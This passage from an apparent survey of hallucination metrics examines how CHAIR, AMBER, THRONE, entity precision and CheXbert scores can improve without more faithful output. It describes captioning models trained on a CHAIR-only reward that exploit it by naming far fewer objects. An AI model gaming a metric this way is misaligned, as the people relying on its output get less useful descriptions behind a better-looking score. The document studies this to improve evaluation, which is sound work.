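VTI lowered CHAIRs by 17 points, but its captions were 18% shorter and its CHAIRi was slightly worse. Alvi and colleagues conclude that a model can improve its CHAIRs by describing less. They argue that EGDR doesn't rely on length alone, since it also lowered CHAIRi and shortened the captions by only 9%.

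That argument is reasonable, but with EGDR, CHAIRs fell by 45% and CHAIRi by only 11%. Under the formula, both can be true only if the number of listed mentions per caption fell by nearly half. Perhaps the captions lost a much larger share of their listed objects than of their words. Or the inventions may have clustered in fewer captions. For example, 50 inventions in 100 captions give a CHAIRs of 50% if each is in a different caption, but 25% if they come in pairs.

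Object recall would help tell these explanations apart, but Alvi and colleagues don't report it. They suggest that future evaluations include a measure of coverage. In their example of a street scene, the unmodified model's caption includes an invented frisbee and a real bus, and the caption produced with EGDR includes neither.

### Checking length and coverage

The simplest check is to report object recall alongside CHAIR. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) did something similar in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* when they tested PAI, which increases a model's attention to the image, on the model Shikra. On AMBER's images, PAI cut the share of descriptions with a fabrication from 48.5% to 21.4%, but coverage of the objects on AMBER's list also fell, from 51.4% to 33.5%.

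Lost recall can be hard to recover. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines four models that were trained to fabricate less using pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tried to restore each model's recall to the original model's level by adjusting a setting. For three of the four, recall on 500 COCO images stayed 11 to 14 points below the original. The fourth, HA-DPO, had lost only 4.5 points and could regain them, but about 61% of its captions then reached the 512-token limit.

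Researchers can also compare captions of equal length. Wu, Zhang and Song did this for their own method, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes. They cut every caption to its first 64 tokens and calculated CHAIR again. The CHAIRs scores without and with their method were:

| Model | Full captions | First 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 35.8% | 43.4% → 30.8% |
| Shikra | 61.0% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 32.0% |
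| Qwen-VL | 50.8% → 38.0% | 30.4% → 28.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% → 36.0% | 38.6% → 28.2% |

For three models, a gain of about ten points or more remains. For Qwen-VL, the gain shrinks from 12.8 points to 2, and CHAIRi on the shortened captions is slightly worse with the method (9.95%) than without it (9.80%). However, cutting the captions discards the later text, where inventions are most common, so this check can understate the benefit of a method that helps mainly there. A better check would have both versions write complete captions of the same length.

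Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the token limit is the same. At 64 tokens, unmodified LLaVA models had a CHAIRs score of 21.0% in the study by Xing and colleagues, 28.0% in the study by Sandhu and colleagues, and 43.4% in this study.

A third option is to sort captions by length and compare models within each group. *EVA-Cap* (2026), which trains a model to describe videos, reports fabrication separately for captions of under 700 tokens, 700 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Its model fabricated less than the rival model DiaDem in the two shorter groups but more in the longest, a reversal that a single average would have hidden.

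*Attention Reallocation* (Tu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AttnReal, a method that shifts a model's attention from words it has already written to the image. The researchers can vary the method's strength, so they can compare it with others at a similar CHAIR score or a similar F1, which combines precision and recall. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAI, another method, had a CHAIRs of 29.6% and an F1 of 76.0. At a similar CHAIRs of 30.6%, AttnReal had an F1 of 78.3. A stronger setting lowered its CHAIRs to 23.0%, with an F1 of 77.3, close to the unmodified model's 77.1. Beyond a certain strength, recall and F1 fell, which the researchers attribute to the model mentioning only the most prominent objects.

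Comparing methods this way makes it harder for a model to score better by saying less, but F1 can stay the same while recall falls. For example, 80% precision and 80% recall give an F1 of 80%, as do 95% precision and about 69% recall. Papers should therefore also report recall.

### Repeating what is really there

CHAIRi also falls if a model keeps mentioning the same real object, because the program counts every mention. If a caption has four mentions of listed objects and one is invented, its CHAIRi is 25%. If the model then names a real dog eight more times, CHAIRi drops to 1/12, or about 8%, even though the caption still contains the invented object.

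Wu, Zhang and Song found that this happens in practice. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 with PAI describes a photograph of scissors by repeatedly saying that the scissors are on a table and the handle is visible. They measured repetition as the share of six-word sequences in a caption that repeat an earlier one. For LLaVA-1.5, PAI raised this share from 0.17% to 2.7%. PAI also had the lowest CHAIRi of all the methods they tested on that model, 10.1%, compared with 17.8% for the unmodified model. They don't report how much of the difference comes from repetition.

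A more extreme case is DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers in a model. On Shikra, it raised the share of repeated sequences from 0.04% to 28.6%, yet CHAIRs improved from 61.0% to 50.6% and CHAIRi from 18.6% to 16.8%. Repeating a real object can't lower CHAIRs directly, but a model stuck in a loop mentions nothing new, so it has fewer chances to invent something.

A word count won't reveal repetition, because a looping caption can be as long as a normal one. F1 may not reveal it either. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 75.2 both with and without PAI. In the same tests, AttnReal repeated itself about five times as often as unmodified LLaVA-1.5. The matched comparisons by Tu and colleagues could not detect this.

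The effect on CHAIRi is easy to remedy by counting each category only once per caption, so that the dog counts once however often the model mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues define the metric this way, as a comparison between two sets of objects.

### Avoiding the listed words

A model can also keep its output as long and varied but stop using the words that the metric checks. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues built an extreme version, TD-Restrict, by changing the TopDown captioning model. They made every listed word for an object absent from the image so improbable that the model would not produce it. Such a model gets a CHAIR score of zero, whatever else it writes.

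TD-Restrict needs the reference record for each image, which is the answer key, so it was not meant as a practical remedy. The researchers used it to study how the older caption scores respond when fabricated content is removed. For one photograph, TopDown described a cat lying on the ground with a frisbee. There was no cat, and TD-Restrict described a black and white animal instead. Its caption is vaguer but true, although it leaves out the frisbee, which was real.

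In another example, TopDown's caption included a nonexistent cat on a bed, while TD-Restrict's caption described a bed with a blanket and a pillow. Neither "blanket" nor "pillow" is on CHAIR's list, so CHAIR couldn't have detected a mistake in either word. Both words were probably correct, since TD-Restrict's caption scored higher on SPICE, which compares captions with ones people wrote.

Blocking a word can also change the rest of the sentence. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the words after an invention differed between the two models 47.3% of the time. The change can help, because one invention may lead to another, such as an invented dog followed by an invented frisbee.

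The controller built by Sandhu and colleagues is much milder and doesn't need the answers. At each step, it calculates *g*, the share of the 32 heads' attention that falls on the image. If *g* is below 0.08, it subtracts

$$10 \times (0.08-g)$$

from the score of every object word in a vocabulary taken from COCO. These scores determine how likely the model is to choose each word next. The largest possible penalty is 0.8, which cuts a word's odds against an unpenalised word to about 45% of what they were.

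The penalty applies only to the kind of words that CHAIR checks. When the heads attend little to the image, it makes "bench" less likely but not "fountain", so some of the probability moves from listed objects to unlisted ones. On its own, the controller lowered CHAIRs from 37.0% to 31.0%, while the captions became one word longer on average, so brevity can't explain the drop. The model may have replaced the invented objects with real ones, with invented ones that CHAIR doesn't list, or with remarks about the scene.

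Neither study counted unlisted fabrications, so this kind of avoidance is possible but unconfirmed here. It is a realistic possibility because Wang and Lai found more unlisted fabrications when their own method checked only the words on AMBER's list. A researcher could test for it by having people check every object in a sample of captions, or by penalising one set of words and scoring the captions on another.

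### Training on the score

So far, any gaming of the metric has been a side effect, but it becomes more likely if training directly rewards a better score. Nguyen and colleagues considered using precision (1 minus CHAIRi) as the reward, but they point out that a model could exploit this by naming fewer objects.

A small example shows why. Suppose a photograph has four listed objects on record, and the model considers five possible objects, starting with the one it is most sure of:

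| Objects named | Chance that the last one is real | Expected precision | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | 65% |
| 3 | 80% | 91% | 78% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 30% | 73% | 81% |

Precision is highest if the model names only one object. Each further object is less certain than the ones before it, so adding it lowers precision on average. F1 is highest with four objects, because leaving out a real object also lowers F1.

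Nguyen and colleagues therefore used F1 as the reward, under the name Object Consistency Score. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its original choice of words, since otherwise it might have produced a bare list of objects. They then trained InstructBLIP with each reward and compared the results:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 27.1% | 60.9% |
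| CHAIR only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The model trained only on CHAIR has the best CHAIRi and CHAIRs in the table, even though it left out about four-fifths of the objects on record. Training on the metric can therefore improve the score while making the descriptions much worse.

The improvement with the F1 reward is harder to dismiss. In the main comparison, where the unmodified model starts from a slightly different score, CHAIRs falls from 59.1% to 17.8%, while recall falls only from 71.3% to 70.2%. The drop in CHAIRs is 41 percentage points, or 70% of the original rate, though the researchers describe it in the abstract as a reduction of up to 41%. The captions also became shorter, from 110 tokens to 81, but this explains only a small part of the drop. If listed mentions had fallen in proportion, the formula would predict a CHAIRs of about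 48%. The result comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained LLaVA the same way, its CHAIRs fell from 62.7% to 22.2%, but they don't report its recall.

The F1 reward can also encourage a model to name objects that are probably absent. If the number of objects on record is fixed, naming another object raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being present is more than half the current F1. The trained model's precision and recall give an F1 of about 80%, so at that level naming an object with a 45% chance of being present raises the expected F1. A reward that put more weight on precision would discourage such guesses, but it would also bring back some of the incentive to write short captions.

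In a parallel case from video, *EVA-Cap* reverses the order: it first rewards a model for covering the events in a video, then tries adding a reward for precision. With the added reward, average output length fell from 748 tokens to 625, and the measure of fabricated content fell from 17.7 to 16.2. But missed content rose from 19.0 to 20.9, and fabrication relative to length rose from 8.1 to 8.9. The researchers conclude that the precision reward made the model more conservative but no more faithful for the length of its output.

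Adding recall to the reward discourages a model from leaving out real listed objects, but it does nothing about unlisted ones. Take a photograph of a man, a dog and a bench:

| Objects in the caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, dog, bench and an invented umbrella | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| man, dog, bench and an invented fountain | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| man, dog, bench and an invented fountain, statue and accordion | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |

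Replacing the umbrella with a fountain earns a perfect reward, and adding two more unlisted inventions doesn't lower it. Although the reward doesn't encourage a model to invent an accordion, it favours an unlisted word over a listed one that might be wrong. Recall can't prevent this, because it counts only listed objects that are really there.

The COCO scores that Nguyen and colleagues report can't show whether their model learned to do this, because the reward and the test use the same 80 categories. Their other evidence suggests it did little of this. In the skier example, the trained model also dropped invented objects outside those categories, and it improved on a test that covers more kinds of object.

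## Do gains on the list carry over to other fabrications?

When a method lowers a model's CHAIR score, the errors CHAIR can't detect may also fall, stay the same or rise. Researchers can only tell by running a wider test on the same model with and without the method. So far, methods that make a model rely more on the image have usually improved wider measures too, though by very different amounts. One method that targeted the words on CHAIR's list improved the CHAIR score but left a broader score unchanged.

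Wang and Lai found that about half of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B invented were on AMBER's list, and that its overall fabrication rate was 5.1%. Suppose a method halves the rate for listed objects. A score confined to the list would show the same improvement whatever happened to the unlisted rate, but the overall rate would not. If the unlisted rate also halves, the overall rate falls to about 2.6%. If the unlisted rate stays the same, the overall rate falls only to about 3.8%. If the unlisted rate rises by half, the overall rate doesn't improve.

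### Reasons to expect either result

A model that invents a bench or a fountain is probably making the same mistake in both cases, completing a familiar phrase without enough support from the image. The same habit can lead it to describe a blue banana as yellow. A method that makes the model use the image more should therefore reduce all of these errors, whether or not the words are on the list.

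Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) offer some evidence of this kind in *Focus Matters*. In the middle layers of the image encoder, they take the quarter of image patches that receive the least attention and replace the information from each with an average over the whole image. They then recalculate how likely LLaVA-1.5-7B is to write the object words in its earlier captions. The probability fell by about 14% on average for invented objects and about 2% for real ones, so the change doesn't simply discourage the model from naming objects. But the words they tested probably all came from CHAIR's list.

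There are also good reasons to expect no carry-over. A method can act directly on the listed words, as the controller built by Sandhu and colleagues does, or train on a reward that counts only those words. Even a general method has settings, and researchers may choose them using a test of COCO objects. This is a smaller concern than a penalty on the words themselves if the method has only one or two settings, because it then has little room to adapt to 80 particular categories.

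### Six methods, two measures each

The table below compares six methods. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce SIRA in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* SIRA runs the model's later layers twice for each word, once with access to the image and once without, then favours words that depend on the image. They also test MaskCD, which makes a similar comparison by masking some of the model's attention heads.

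*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalTrapper, which provokes inventions by making the model continue a finished description with "There is also" and by asking it to imagine what lies outside the frame. HalTrapper uses the answers to identify objects the model is likely to invent, and makes them less probable in the final description. Ben-Kish and colleagues test their training method, MOCHa, against TLC-A, an earlier method that targets the objects on CHAIR's list.

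| Method and model | CHAIRs | Wider measure | Recall or coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.6% → 43.6% | AMBER descriptions with an invention: 33.7% → 21.6% | AMBER: 50.7% → 53.7% | not reported |
| MaskCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.6% → 44.2% | AMBER descriptions with an invention: 33.7% → 31.6% | AMBER: 50.7% → 52.4% | not reported |
| HalTrapper, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.6% → 48.6% | AMBER descriptions with an invention: 47.9% → 36.3% | COCO: 76.4% → 77.7% | 105.2 → 100.9 |
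| Kim and colleagues' method, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.0% → 32.2% | MMHal-Bench answers with a fabrication: 60.4% → 60.4% | not reported (F1: 75.3 → 73.8) | not reported |
| MOCHa, BLIP-Large | 3.5% → 3.1% | OpenCHAIR: 19.2% → 18.3% | not reported | not reported |
| TLC-A, BLIP-Large | 3.5% → 2.8% | OpenCHAIR: 19.2% → 19.2% | not reported | not reported |

The two measures agree for SIRA, HalTrapper and MOCHa but diverge for TLC-A and for Kim and colleagues' method, at least on the overall MMHal-Bench rate. MaskCD is in between, since its CHAIRs is almost as good as SIRA's but its AMBER result barely improves. Only the HalTrapper comparison reports both recall and length on COCO, and neither changes enough to explain its gain.

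Nguyen and colleagues also report a smaller gain on Visual Genome than on COCO. The share of captions with a fabrication fell from 72.0% to 43.0% on Visual Genome and from 59.1% to 17.8% on COCO. But they used each dataset's own annotations for the reward, so these results don't test whether gains on one list carry over to another.

### A reward without a word list

MOCHa and TLC-A make the most direct comparison, because one avoids the list and the other aims at it. MOCHa trains a captioning model by reinforcement learning. For a generated caption, the reward is

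$$r = \alpha\, r_f + (1-\alpha)\, r_a + \beta K$$

*r_f* measures fidelity. A language model estimates the probability *p* that the caption contradicts a human caption of the same image, and *r_f* is 1 − 2*p*, averaged over the human captions. *r_a* measures how close the caption is in meaning to the human ones, which discourages the captioning model from leaving out detail. *K* penalises the captioning model for moving too far from its original choice of words. Ben-Kish and colleagues set *α* to 0.5. Captions lost detail when they rewarded fidelity alone, and rewarding only closeness didn't reduce fabrication.

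Nothing in the reward refers to COCO's 80 categories. A caption that changes a drum into a guitar can lose reward, and so can one that gets an action wrong. The results for both captioning models were:

| | CHAIRi | OpenCHAIR | Chance of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 2.3% | 19.2% | 0.244 |
| with TLC-A | 1.9% | 19.2% | 0.241 |
| with MOCHa | 2.1% | 18.3% | 0.206 |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% | 17.0% | 0.207 |
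| with TLC-A | 1.3% | 17.0% | 0.206 |
| with MOCHa | 1.4% | 16.6% | 0.199 |

TLC-A has a better CHAIRi than MOCHa for both models, but it does not change the score on OpenCHAIR, which covers a much wider range of objects. Someone choosing between the methods by CHAIR would therefore pick the one that made no improvement on that wider range. MOCHa's lower chance of contradiction is weaker evidence in its favour because MOCHa trains on that measure.

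Even MOCHa's gains only partly carry over. With BLIP-2, CHAIRi fell by 18% of its original value and OpenCHAIR by about 2%. CHAIR uses COCO photographs and OpenCHAIR uses computer-generated pictures, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than unfamiliar objects.

The differences are also small. COCO's test set has about 5,000 images, so TLC-A's drop in CHAIRs for BLIP-Large, from 3.5% to 2.8%, means about 35 fewer flagged captions, and MOCHa's drop means about 20 fewer. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models show the same pattern, but these results can't show precisely how much of the gain carries over.

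After Wang and Lai's list-only check, the model replaced some blocked objects with unlisted inventions, which is stronger evidence that a list-based fix can fail outside the list. An example from Zheng, Qian and colleagues shows what such a substitution might look like. LLaVA-1.5 describes a girl with a kite and mentions a car in the background, but with HalTrapper it mentions a carousel there instead. CHAIR's list includes "car" but not "carousel", so if the car was invented, the score improves whether or not there is a carousel.

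### Why agreement with AMBER proves less than it seems to

AMBER is the usual companion to CHAIR. *Same Attention, Different Truths* describes it as 1,004 images with detailed object annotations and four scores for descriptions. Let *R* be the set of listed objects that a description mentions, *A* the set that annotators recorded as present, and *T* a set of absent objects that a person or model might expect in that scene. For a single description, three of the scores are

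$$\text{CHAIR}=\frac{|R\setminus A|}{|R|},\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|},\qquad \text{Cog}=\frac{|R\cap T|}{|R|}$$

CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, much like CHAIRi. Cover is object recall. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are plausible but absent, such as a surfboard on an empty beach. Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one absent object, so it corresponds to CHAIRs.

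All four scores compare words with annotated lists, so none detects a wrong colour or an object that the annotators didn't list. AMBER uses different photographs from COCO and a longer list, so a gain on both tests suggests that a method hasn't merely adapted to COCO. Such a gain doesn't show that the method also reduces fabrications outside the lists.

Cog has a similar limit. SIRA roughly halved the Cog score, from 3.8% to 1.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.9% to 0.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that SIRA removes fabrications that come from expectation. This is plausible, but only for expectations the annotators shared.

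CHAIR and AMBER are similar in design but agree less than one might expect. Qin and colleagues compare eight versions of each model: the original and one for each of seven methods. The rank correlation between the versions' CHAIRs and AMBER Hal scores (1 for identical order, 0 for no relationship) is about 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.52 for Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, MaskCD and another method, ICT, have nearly equal CHAIRs scores of 44.2% and 44.5%, but their Hal scores are 31.6% and 23.1%.

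The disagreement can also go the other way. VCD compares the model's output with its output for a distorted image. In tests by Zheng, Qian and colleagues, it hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs (58.6% to 58.2%) but improved Hal, lowering it from 47.9% to 38.1%. On the newer Qwen2-VL, VCD made Hal worse, raising it from 50.3% to 53.2%.

AMBER also has questions for a model to answer, including some about attributes and relations. *VIGOR* (2026), a paper on models that don't have to write words from left to right, reports CHAIR, the four description scores, and accuracy and F1 on the questions. These measures cover more than CHAIR alone, but a single accuracy figure for all the questions doesn't show which kinds of error became less common, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct description.

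### Do colours and relations improve as well?

Kim and colleagues tested this with MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, twelve in each of eight categories. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 6 and decides whether it contains a fabrication.

| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs | 41.0% → 32.2% | 31.4% → 29.8% | 28.6% → 27.8% |
| CHAIRi | 11.8% → 9.9% | 7.6% → 6.9% | 7.1% → 6.9% |
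| Answers with a fabrication | 60.4% → 60.4% | 26.0% → 24.0% | 26.0% → 22.9% |
| Attribute score | 2.42 → 3.08 | 3.83 → 3.83 | 3.42 → 3.67 |
| Relation score | 1.58 → 1.83 | 4.50 → 4.58 | 4.17 → 4.17 |

No score got worse, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends to attributes and relations. But the size of the CHAIR gain doesn't predict the size of the other gains. LLaVA had by far the largest drop in CHAIRs but no change in its rate of fabricated answers, while InternVL had the smallest drop in CHAIRs and the largest drop in that rate.

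The samples are tiny. InternVL gave three fewer fabricated answers out of 96. Qwen's relation score rose by a total of one point over twelve questions, which could be a judge giving one answer a 5 instead of a 4. Only LLaVA's attribute gain, eight points over twelve questions, is sizable. The small sample also means that LLaVA's unchanged count of 58 fabricated answers doesn't rule out a real improvement. Kim and colleagues also let the share of replaced image patches vary between 20% and 25% for this test, after fixing it at 25% for CHAIR. They don't report MMHal-Bench results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model with their largest CHAIR gain (45.0% to 30.8%).

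Zheng, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the accuracy of descriptions of 50 COCO images from 1 to 10, and told it to look for wrong counts, positions and colours as well as invented objects. HalTrapper raised the average from 6.06 to 6.12, a very small gain compared with its ten-point drop in CHAIRs. With 50 images, it is possible that other errors remained and dominated the rating, or that GPT-4o's scale was too coarse to show the improvement. The researchers describe HalTrapper as a method for invented objects and list attribute and relation errors among its limitations.

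### What THRONE found about earlier tests

THRONE, the benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, approaches the question by comparing whole models. It keeps a fixed list of classes but replaces word matching with questions. A model first describes an image in detail. Three small language models then read only the description and answer whether it implies that a given object is present. Each answers three wordings of the question, and THRONE counts a verdict only if all nine answers agree.

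The language models go through all 80 COCO classes for each of 5,000 images, which makes 400,000 image-class pairs and 3.6 million answers for every model tested. This catches remarks such as the one about the fruit shop's hypothetical shoppers. In the researchers' manual check, THRONE made about half as many misjudgments as CHAIR. But none of the questions is about accordions, so an invented accordion still has no effect on the score.

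For its main score, THRONE calculates precision *P* and recall *R* for each class, averages over classes and combines them as

$$F^{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

This gives precision more weight than recall, so an invented object costs more than an omitted one.

Kaul and colleagues found that progress on POPE, the earlier yes/no test, often doesn't reduce fabrication in free descriptions. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between POPE and THRONE scores was only 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when they extended POPE to every class and image. With so few models, both figures are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one, so the individual cases are more informative.

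The clearest case is LLaVA. From version 1.3 to 1.5, its F1 on POPE rose from 73.0 to 86.1, but its THRONE score fell from 76.5 to 66.8. The older version's precision and recall on POPE imply that it answered yes to about 85% of the questions, though yes was correct for only half. Answering yes less often raised its POPE score a lot without making its descriptions more reliable. Two other successor models also did better on POPE and worse on THRONE, but their THRONE scores fell by less than a point.

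This evidence is about yes/no questions, not CHAIR, which already scores free descriptions. A more relevant test of carry-over between lists is to compare THRONE scores on COCO with those on Objects365, which has more classes. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 after leaving out one model as an outlier. The correlation is about 0.70 when calculated from their published scores for all 11 models, largely because LLaVA-1.5 is ninth on COCO and second on Objects365. So models that fabricate less on one list tend to fabricate less on another, as expected from the visual-grounding argument, but LLaVA-1.5, one of the field's most common test models, is a large exception.

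Kaul and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 to list objects as present or absent before describing an image. When the training lists came from COCO's annotations, the model's average precision on THRONE rose from 69.9% to 87.2%. Adding annotations from Visual Genome, which names many more kinds of object, gave a slightly lower 86.1%. The wider training might have led the model to invent fewer objects outside COCO's classes, but THRONE on COCO would not measure that.

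### How much of the difference is chance?

Before asking whether a gain carries over, a reader should check that there is a gain. A CHAIRs score is a share of a sample of images, and another sample would give another score. For a score *p* from *n* images, the approximate 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In Sandhu and colleagues' tests, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIRs of 37.0% on 400 images, with a margin of error of 4.7 points (about 32% to 42%). If two such scores came from separate samples, a difference of less than about six points could easily be chance. The full method lowered the score by 14 points, to 23.0%, which is well above that threshold, but the controller lowered it by only six, to 31.0%.

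Researchers normally test both versions on the same images, which can narrow the margin of error. The margin then depends on how many captions change. Suppose 60 of 500 captions lose their inventions and 40 others gain one. CHAIRs falls by 4 points, with a margin of about 3.9. If 30 lose theirs and 10 gain one, CHAIRs also falls by 4 points, but the margin is only 2.5. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two totals.

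Kim and colleagues report paired intervals for some comparisons. CHAIRs was 11.6 points lower (interval 6.6 to 16.6) when they chose the image patches with the least attention rather than the most. A similar comparison in the later layers gave a 4.2-point difference, with an interval that reached zero. By that standard, their gains of 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.8 for InternVL-2.5, or eight and four captions out of 500, are too small to distinguish from chance.

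Rankings of methods are even less secure. SIRA, MaskCD and ICT are within one point of each other on LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs, so COCO gives no real basis for choosing among them. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8.5-point gap between MaskCD and ICT on AMBER's 1,004 images. Alvi and colleagues' method has a CHAIRs of 29.0%, compared with 30.5% for a version that makes adjustments equally often, and they credit the timing of the adjustments for the difference. With 500 images, that difference would be seven or eight captions. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports a spread with its scores, such as 20.4% ± 2.8 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, which lets readers discount small differences.

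Larger samples would help, and CHAIR takes few enough resources to make them practical. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 points with 500 images, 1.4 with about 5,000, and one with about 9,600. Wider tests need the extra images even more. A 96-question test has a margin of up to ten points, so it can miss a real reduction in attribute or relation errors as easily as it can show a false one.

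## Do entity lists for text have the same blind spots?

Scores that match names or labels in text share most of CHAIR's blind spots, though not always the one for unlisted items. A score for summaries can look names up in the source document, so it can catch an invented name that isn't on any list, but it doesn't measure whether what the summary says about the names is true. Some scores for chest X-ray reports use a short fixed list, and researchers have compared these scores with error counts from radiologists.

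### Checking the names in a summary

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, use a standard program to find the names in a summary, then look for each one in the source document:

$$\text{entity precision}=\frac{\text{names in the summary that also occur in the source}}{\text{all names in the summary}}$$

In one example, a model wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article mentioned Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so entity precision is 2/3. Entity precision can count the UK as an error without a predefined list of entities, but CHAIR ignores a guitar because COCO has no category for it.

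The other gaps remain. Suppose the source says, "Acme bought Birch in 2019."

| Summary | Score | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acme bought Birch in 2019. | 2/2 | nothing |
| Birch bought Acme in 2019. | 2/2 | buyer and seller are swapped |
| Acme bought Birch in 2015. | 2/2 | the year |
| Acme sued Birch. | 2/2 | the event is invented |
| The takeover cost 400 jobs. | 0/0 | the claim is invented but contains no name |
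| Acme, an Ohio firm, bought Birch. | 2/3 | Ohio is not in the source, though it may be true |

The swapped summary gets a perfect score for the same reason as the caption in which the dog walks the man. The year doesn't affect the score because Nan and colleagues check only seven types of name, including people, places, organisations and events. They leave out dates and numbers, which people write in too many different ways to match reliably.

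Their matching rule is also lenient. A name of several words passes if any of those words, apart from ones like "the", occurs in the source. This lets "Barack Obama" match an article that contains only "Obama", but "Michelle Obama" would match it too. An invented "Harvard University" also passes if the article contains the word "university". CHAIR's wide synonym groups hide similar mistakes. The rule can also reject a correct name, such as "Britain" when the article contains only "UK".

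Nan and colleagues checked ten summaries by hand and found no mistakes in identifying or matching names. This result is reassuring for ordinary cases, but ten summaries from that dataset contain only about twenty names.

True background facts are a bigger source of false alarms. In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, the reference summary is often the article's first sentence, and the rest of the article serves as the source. Only 79.3% of the names in these human-written summaries occur in the source, so the score counts about a fifth of them as fabricated.

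Nan and colleagues give an example of fabrication in which a machine-written summary places a cathedral in Surrey. The details fit Guildford Cathedral, which is in Surrey. The summary still contains a fabrication in the strict sense, because it adds information that isn't in its source, but a reader who only cares whether the information is true would have no reason to object.

Nan and colleagues also used the rule to clean XSum's training data, removing about a third of the examples because their summaries contained an unmatched name. For BART, a summarisation model, this raised entity precision from 93.6% to 98.2%. The model clearly invented fewer names, but the researchers used the same rule to filter the training data and score the results, so the gain doesn't show that other errors fell. The new summary of the coffee article says that a taste for coffee may be in our DNA. It names no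 person or place, so it contains nothing that entity precision measures.

### How many summary errors involve an invented name?

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three people check every sentence of 2,250 machine-written news summaries and sort the errors into types. They illustrate each type with a false summary of a short text about vaccines, which says that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Entity precision would catch only one of the seven:

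| Type of error | Example | Name missing from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | none |
| Entity | the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine | none |
| Circumstance | the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | none |
| Coreference | "they" refers to nobody mentioned | none |
| Link between statements | clinical trials came before DNA sequencing | none |
| Not in the article | China has started trials | China |
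| Grammar | the sentence is too garbled to mean anything | none |

The "entity" label is misleading here because it covers any wrong participant in an event, including swapped roles. The Acme and Birch mistake would be an entity error that entity precision misses. Entity errors were one of the two most common types on both datasets Pagnoni and colleagues used. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries run to several sentences, the other was coreference errors, and on XSum it was material not in the article. Entity precision should therefore be more useful on XSum, although a statement can go beyond the article without containing a new name.

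Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how much the score misses. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 27% of BART's summaries on CNN/DailyMail. Nan and colleagues found that 99.4% of the names in BART's summaries there were in the source. If BART's summaries contain about five names each, as the human ones do, they average 0.03 unmatched names, so at most 3% of them can contain one. At least 24 of every 27 flawed summaries would then get a perfect score. The studies used different samples of articles and separately trained copies of BART, but even with twice as many names per summary, the score would miss most of the flawed ones.

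These are old models, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors. But in the study, BART and another pretrained model, BERTSum, produced about half as many flawed summaries as an earlier system, and a larger share of their remaining errors involved pronouns and links between statements. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, aim to reduce errors further with a model that copies whole names from the source. Copying makes the model less likely to invent a name, but it can still attach a real name to the wrong event.

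### Fourteen labels for a chest X-ray

Some scores for models that write chest X-ray reports use CheXbert, a language model that reduces a report to 14 labels, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) and pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can collapse it). Researchers run CheXbert on the generated report and on a radiologist's report of the same X-ray, then calculate CheXbert F1, which combines precision and recall over the labels. *FineRadScore* (2024) describes another version, which turns each report into 14 numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists.

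If the radiologist writes, "Large right pneumothorax, new since yesterday," and the model writes, "Small left pneumothorax, unchanged," both reports get CheXbert's pneumothorax label, so the score is perfect. The label doesn't record the size, the side or the change since the earlier scan, and a doctor who trusted the model's report could treat the wrong lung.

The metric also doesn't count findings outside the 14 labels. Air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel, has no label of its own, so a model can miss it or invent it with little or no effect on the score, as with unlisted objects in a caption.

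Unlike CHAIR, CheXbert accounts for negation, so it labels the pneumothorax in "no pneumothorax" as absent. Radiologists spend much of a report ruling findings out, so plain word matching would be almost useless for these reports.

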